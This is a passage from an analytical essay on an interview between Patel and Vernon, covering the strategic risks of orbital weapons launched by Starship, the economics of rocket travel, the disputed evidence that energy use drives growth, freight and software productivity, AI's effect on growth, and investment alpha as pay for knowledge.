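Vernon expected other countries to respond, first by building their own version of Starship. They might also extend the range of their air defenses, build lasers to destroy satellites, or, in desperation, fill Starlink's orbits with junk. He thought weapons carried on Starship could adapt to many of these measures, which would lead other countries to respond again.

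Vernon concluded that the United States should build such weapons first, since somebody would build them anyway. But the same reasoning would appeal to China, and his argument about Taiwan gets weaker once both sides have the rocket. In his account, orbital weapons extend area denial. They threaten any ships that have to cross open water, including both a Chinese invasion force and an American fleet coming to help. Taiwan might still gain on balance, because an invader has to cross the strait while defenders can wait on land, but the United States would lose much of the freedom of movement that Vernon wanted to restore.

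Vernon suggested keeping some weapons in orbit, from which they could reach a target within minutes. Patel worried that they might fall on cities by accident, and Vernon replied that much of what fell would burn up. A deliberate attack seems the greater worry, because a government with a few minutes' warning could not easily tell whether the incoming weapons were nuclear. Each side would also have a reason to strike the other's launch sites early in a crisis. Such sites are few. Starship flies from Texas, with Florida next and Louisiana planned.

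The law would not prevent any of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. A rod that strikes with the energy of 14 tons of TNT is hard to call a weapon of mass destruction.

American policy has moved toward putting weapons in orbit since the interview, though for missile defense. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the military to develop space-based interceptors, which would destroy missiles soon after launch, as part of the program now called Golden Dome. The Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype interceptors that November. Vernon had mentioned this use in his post, as protection against North Korea.

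Cheaper launches remove only part of the cost of space-based interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that a limited system would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, and that lower launch prices had cut earlier estimates by 30 to 40%. Most of the remaining cost is in the interceptors, so even free launches would leave a very large bill. Similarly, now that solar panels are cheap, even free panels would leave much of the cost of a solar farm.

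A less dramatic military use of cheap launch is replacing lost satellites. Vernon said an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while a Starlink satellite would cost a few hundred thousand, including launch on Starship. An enemy could go broke trying to shoot down a network that provides communications and navigation. This use requires no new weapon, and SpaceX already had about 9,600 satellites in orbit by June 2026. But the newest satellites are much larger than those Vernon had in mind, so each loss would matter more.

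### Los Angeles to Sydney

In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado estimate that a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney would take about 40,000 megawatt-hours by rocket, 20 times the 2,000 it would take by Boeing 747. Rockets compare best with aircraft on very long routes like this one, because they use most of their fuel getting up to speed and then coast.

If a rocket and a plane each carried 400 passengers, energy at $10 per megawatt-hour would cost $1,000 per passenger by rocket and $50 by plane. At $44, the world average for new solar farms, it would cost $4,400 and $220. The rocket's energy bill also limits how cheap a launch can be. At $25 per megawatt-hour, Vernon's price for solar in 2022, the 40,000 megawatt-hours needed for a launch would cost $1 million, the entire cost of a 100-ton launch at $10 per kilogram. SpaceX could come closer to $10 per kilogram with American natural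 gas than with synthetic methane made from today's solar power.

A $1 million launch carrying 400 passengers would cost $2,500 per passenger. If the trip saved 12 hours and a plane ticket would have cost $1,000, the traveler would pay $125 for each hour saved, which plenty of business travelers would accept. At $185 per kilogram, a seat would cost about $46,000, or nearly $3,800 for each hour saved. Only the very rich would buy it, and there may be too few of them to fill a morning flight to Sydney.

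The rocket would also have to leave often, since a three-day wait for a departure would cancel out the time saved by flying faster. One flight a day in each direction means 730 launches a year, more than four times SpaceX's total for 2025. The launch pads would have to be far enough from homes for people to tolerate the noise, but close enough that getting to them didn't take too long.

Safety is the hardest condition to meet. SpaceX's filing reports a success rate of over 99% for its Falcon rockets, which is excellent for launching satellites. At a failure rate of 1%, the Sydney service would lose seven flights a year. To lose only one flight in ten years, it would need a failure rate of one in 7,300, which is still far worse than that of airlines.

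SpaceX's filing lists rocket travel between cities on Earth among its future markets, and Boyle reports that Musk still has it in mind for the long term. Freight could come sooner because nobody would be on board. At $185 per kilogram, sending a 20-kilogram part would cost $3,700, a bargain for a factory that loses more than that every hour it stands idle. The difficulty would be filling the rest of the rocket's 100,000-kilogram load with equally urgent goods.

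## If energy were cheap, what would limit economic growth?

Until about 1970, energy use per person in the United States grew by roughly 2% a year, a trend called the Henry Adams curve. Since then, energy use per person has fallen slightly, while output per person has kept rising, though more slowly than before. Patel asked Vernon whether this meant that an economy could grow at a decent rate without using more energy.

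Vernon replied that efficiency gains have diminishing returns. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for any task, and each saving takes more effort as engineers approach that minimum. For example, replacing a 100-watt bulb with a 6.5-watt LED saves 93.5 watts, but later improvements to that LED can save at most 6.5 watts.

Patel also mentioned an argument from J. Storrs Hall's book *Where's My Flying Car?* that official growth figures overstate progress since 1970, because much of the growth went into making existing machines use less energy. A more efficient washing machine doesn't wash more clothes, but the gain is still real because its owner can spend the savings on something else.

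### Does using more energy cause growth?

Vernon and Dourado wrote that "careful econometric research" had shown that higher energy consumption directly increases growth. Their source, *Energy consumption and economic growth* (Belke, Dobnik and Dreger, 2011), studied 25 rich countries from 1981 to 2007 and found causality in both directions. It used a Granger test, which checks whether adding past energy use to past GDP improves predictions of GDP. Granger causality is weaker than ordinary causation. Factories that expect a boom may buy fuel before they sell anything, so energy use can rise first without causing the boom.

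In a conference summary with the same title, Belke, Dreger and Dobnik estimated that GDP rises by 0.6% when energy use rises by 1%. Their other estimates make it harder to argue for cheap energy. They found no significant effect of energy prices on GDP, and a 1% price cut raised energy use by only 0.14%, about a quarter of the response that Vernon and Dourado assumed. At that rate, the price would have to fall by more than 99% for energy use to double.

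In *Is There Really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?*, Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014) examined 75 single-country studies. If energy use really drives output, studies with more data should find stronger evidence of it. Bruns and colleagues found no genuine effect by this test. Many of the positive results probably came from fitting complicated models to short runs of data, or from journals' preference for significant findings. The paper did find robust evidence that output drives energy use, once researchers account for energy prices. These findings don't directly refute the result from Belke's team, which pooled many countries, and a small effect of energy on output would be hard to detect. But the research is much less settled than Vernon and Dourado's sentence suggests.

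Another way to estimate the benefit is to add up what cheaper energy would be worth to the people who buy it. On Vernon and Dourado's assumptions, Americans would use 40 kilowatts each if the price fell to 0.077 of its current level. The area under the demand curve between the two prices, as a multiple of current spending on energy, is:

(1 − 0.077^0.428) ÷ 0.428 ≈ 1.56

If Americans spend about 6% of GDP on energy, the gain is worth about 9% of GDP. It would happen only once, and ordinary growth of 2% a year adds as much in less than five years. The calculation leaves out any inventions that cheap energy might lead to.

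Arkolakis and Walsh (2024), in *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power*, modeled a less extreme change, in which the United States moves to a grid dominated by solar power with eight hours of battery storage. They project that wholesale electricity prices would fall by 20 to 80% by 2040, depending mostly on local sunshine and land costs. Average wages would rise by only 2 to 3%, because most firms spend little on electricity. An aluminum smelter spends 88 cents on electricity for every dollar it pays its workers, but firms in large cities spend an average of 2.6 cents, so halving the price would save them 1.3 cents per dollar of wages. Eight hours of storage is far less than the two months' supply that Vernon thinks a typical American customer needs for steady power.

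Arkolakis and Walsh's more speculative estimate is larger. American firms have roughly tripled their output per unit of energy since 1970, which took engineers and research money. Fossil fuels are finite, so in Arkolakis and Walsh's model, an economy that depends on them must always have some innovators working on saving energy. Solar panels are capital, and a growing economy can keep building more of them. In the model's long run with solar power, energy efficiency stops improving and all the innovators work on other things.

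This would raise annual productivity growth from 1% to between 1.2 and 1.4%, and leave GDP per worker 5 to 10.5% higher by 2040. Because firms invest more as productivity rises, GDP per worker would grow roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, the projected gain takes about 17 years, so the faster growth would have to start almost immediately. If it started in 2035, GDP per worker would be only 1.5 to 3% higher by 2040.

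### Freight and human capital

Vernon told Patel that he thought the ultimate limit on growth was human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, and that cheap energy would help by freeing people from working out how to use scarce energy. Patel compared this to computing. If chips had stopped improving in 2005, people would still have found interesting uses for them, but many of today's uses would have been impossible. Vernon added that engineers would all have been optimizing old products instead of building new ones.

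Vernon's favorite example was freight. A train uses about a tenth as much fuel as trucks carrying the same load, but trains run less often and may not keep to schedule. A factory that ships by rail has to combine its goods with other shippers' and keep extra inventory in case of delays. Trucks come when the factory needs them, which is why Toyota's production system, with its small inventories, relies on trucks. Vernon expected that if electric, self-driving trucks made road transport cheap enough, a huge amount of freight would move from rail to road, and firms would buy from more distant and more specialized suppliers.

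Vernon expected goods to move from ships to aircraft for the same reason. Stops aren't a problem for cargo, so an electric plane with a 500-mile range could fly from Asia to America by way of Japan and the Aleutian Islands, recharging along the way. He said that if such a plane cost half as much to operate as a jet, air freight would grow enormously, though he gave no figure for how strongly demand responds to price.

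Goods that spend a month at sea tie up money. At 8% interest, financing a $1 million shipment for a month costs about $6,700, or less than 1% of its value. Saving that interest would rarely cover the cost of air freight by itself. The other benefit Vernon mentioned is probably larger. With faster shipping, a company can wait longer to decide what to order and is less likely to receive things it no longer wants.

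Faster travel would also help people use their skills. Vernon and Dourado cite evidence that people in very different societies spend about 1.1 hours a day traveling, so when transport gets faster they go farther. Vernon imagined someone living in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and commuting to a better job in Minneapolis. Both cities would look much the same, but workers would have more employers to choose from, and employers would have more workers.

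However, energy is only one of the costs in these examples. Vernon titled a 2024 post *Human Driving Increases Transportation Cost 10x*. If drivers add that much to the cost, automation could do more than cheap electricity to move freight onto the roads.

### Why software raises productivity slowly

Vernon told Patel that the complexity of the world makes it hard for software to make up for a shortage of skilled people, even though copying a program costs almost nothing. To automate a process, programmers have to describe every case that can arise, and they naturally start with the easy ones.

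Suppose the first version of a billing program handles 80% of a company's invoices. Each new version takes as much work as the first and handles 80% of the remaining invoices. The second version adds 16 percentage points, the third 3.2 and the fourth only 0.64. The company still needs someone who understands the unusual invoices.

Even when automation works, it may speed up the wrong step. Patel recalled an example from Vernon's blog about a factory whose managers believed it was already efficient. The main treatment of its steel parts took seconds, but a manager had found it cheaper to send them elsewhere for the next stage, which added weeks. The parts spent only 0.1% of their production time being processed, so making every machine twice as fast would have cut total production time by only 0.05%. Vernon said it is often better to redesign a part so that it is easy to make, after which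 it may not be worth automating.

Vernon thought one company had to control the whole process in complicated physical businesses, such as making cars or running shops. He thought that if ten software vendors were involved instead, they would spend their time in meetings about specifications. This is partly why he expected the gains to spread slowly. His post, which Marginal Revolution quoted, gives the assembly line as a precedent, since only a few of the thousands of carmakers the United States has had managed to adopt it and compete.

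Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, which fits Vernon's account. As a rough illustration, suppose coding became 2.8 times faster and the rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build, didn't speed up. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The real process is more complicated, and AI may well speed up testing too, but somebody has to find and fix each slow step.

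### Know-how in a car plant

Factories show that a company can build knowledge into its equipment and routines. Vernon cited research by economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, who used production records to track defects as a car assembly plant started making new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When the plant later added a second shift, its defect rate was about as low as the first shift's, although its workers had far less practice. In Vernon's summary, once a plant is running well, it hardly matters which workers are there.

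Workers still supply much of the knowledge. Vernon said that people on the line have often known about a problem for weeks before engineers notice it. The engineers and workers then agree on a better method and make it standard, or change the equipment so that nobody can fit a part incorrectly. Toyota uses cards that travel between workstations and show each worker what to make and when, so people need to talk to each other less.

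Workers have little reason to share what they know if they will lose their jobs as a result. According to Vernon, companies that adopt Toyota's methods therefore almost always promise not to lay anyone off, and use the higher productivity to sell more. That promise is expensive for a firm that can't increase its sales.

### Computing and AI

Patel asked whether cheap energy would make it almost free to train an AI model. Vernon thought chips would remain the limit for a while, until manufacturers found a better way to make them. He made an exception for phones, because people care about how long a charge lasts.

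Four years later, chips are still scarce, but delivering the electricity has also become a problem. The International Energy Agency has named delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory among the limits on data centers. Cheap power at a solar farm is little use to a data center that can't connect to it. New power plants also have to wait, and Arkolakis and Walsh cite waits of up to five years for approval to join the American grid, compared with two years in 2008. Vernon argues in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (2024) for avoiding the grid by running data centers on their own solar panels and batteries.

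He has also written about using AI to get more work done. According to the summary of *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (2024), AI "needs a different environment than humans to take advantage of its speed". This extends his view of software, since a company may have to reorganize before it benefits much from fast AI agents. In *The Outsize Impact of AI Logistics* (2025), he predicts that automated logistics will heavily affect a third of GDP.

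If automation made a third of the economy free, and people wanted everything in the same proportions as before, the workers and machines it released could raise total output by half. Growth would then depend on whatever was still hard to produce. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in a 2017 paper on AI and growth that as automated goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the parts of the economy that improve slowly limit overall growth.

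In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu went further, concluding that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could do almost all human work, though they cautioned against confidence in it. More output would pay for more computers, which would produce still more output. Arkolakis and Walsh make much the same argument about energy, which stops being scarce once an economy can build more of its source. If AI could replace skilled people that completely, Vernon's ultimate limit would go away.

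The disagreement is therefore largely about the last tasks that AI can't do. Judging by Vernon's experience with software, there will be many of these tasks, and they will be slow to automate. But his argument assumes that programmers have to write down each rare case in advance, so it is much weaker if an AI system can handle unfamiliar cases on its own.

### Alpha as pay for knowledge

Vernon's advice to investors also rests on his belief that know-how is scarce. He explained it to Patel using the economist Eugene Fama's three kinds of information. The first is past prices, which he said won't make money for even the smartest person in the world. The second is public information, such as company reports, from which an extremely clever investor may earn a little. The third is private information, which takes much less genius to profit from and is legal to use if the investor acquires it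 legally.

Some of what looks like alpha comes from sources other than knowledge. Vernon notes in his post on beating the market that Fama and Kenneth French found higher returns on small companies and on shares that were cheap relative to the firms' accounting value. An investor could have bought such shares by following a simple rule. Luck matters too. Vernon bought Tesla shares in 2014, but he told Patel he had no idea the company would become so valuable. He bought them because he enjoyed reading its reports and wanted an excuse for the time he spent on them.

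When an investor's alpha, or return above the market's, comes from knowledge, some of it is pay for work. Patel gave the example of the young Warren Buffett going into factories and questioning people about every part of the business. As Buffett grew richer, his returns fell because good uses for more money are harder to find. Patel saw this as the opposite of Thomas Piketty's claim that larger fortunes earn higher returns.

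The same research earns more when the investor has more money, up to a point. Suppose 500 hours of research raises an investor's return by five percentage points. Someone investing $100,000 would earn an extra $5,000, or $10 an hour. Someone investing $10 million would earn an extra $1,000 an hour, enough to hire experts. Someone investing $100 billion may be unable to buy enough of a promising small company for the research to matter. Returns could therefore rise with wealth across most of the population but fall for someone like Buffett.

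Evidence from Scandinavia supports the first part of Piketty's claim. Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found in 2020 that wealthier people earned higher returns, and that differences in returns between investors persisted for years. Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini also found higher returns among wealthy Swedes, but attributed them mainly to taking more market risk, which doesn't count as alpha. Patel's point about Buffett may be right, but it doesn't overturn Piketty's claim about the rich in general.

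Vernon had better evidence that some profits are disguised pay. He recalled a study in which profits "drop like a rock" after a business's founder dies unexpectedly. He couldn't remember who wrote it, but his description fits a 2019 paper by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick. They found that profits at private American firms fell by about three quarters after an owner retired or died early. Most of those profits evidently depended on the owner's work, though tax records had counted them as income from owning a business.

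This seems to conflict with the car plant, where new workers could take over without harming quality. One difference is that a plant repeats the same job hundreds of times a day, so engineers can find the best method and build it into the line. A founder decides which customers to trust or what to sell next, and may face each decision only once. Vernon also pointed out that founders who die unexpectedly haven't trained anyone to replace them, so they could probably have passed on some of what they knew.

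Even the car plant needed people who knew how to set it up. Less experienced workers could then keep it producing good cars, but designing a better plant would take engineers again. Growth depends on that design work, and cheap energy helps with it only to the extent that it frees people to do it.
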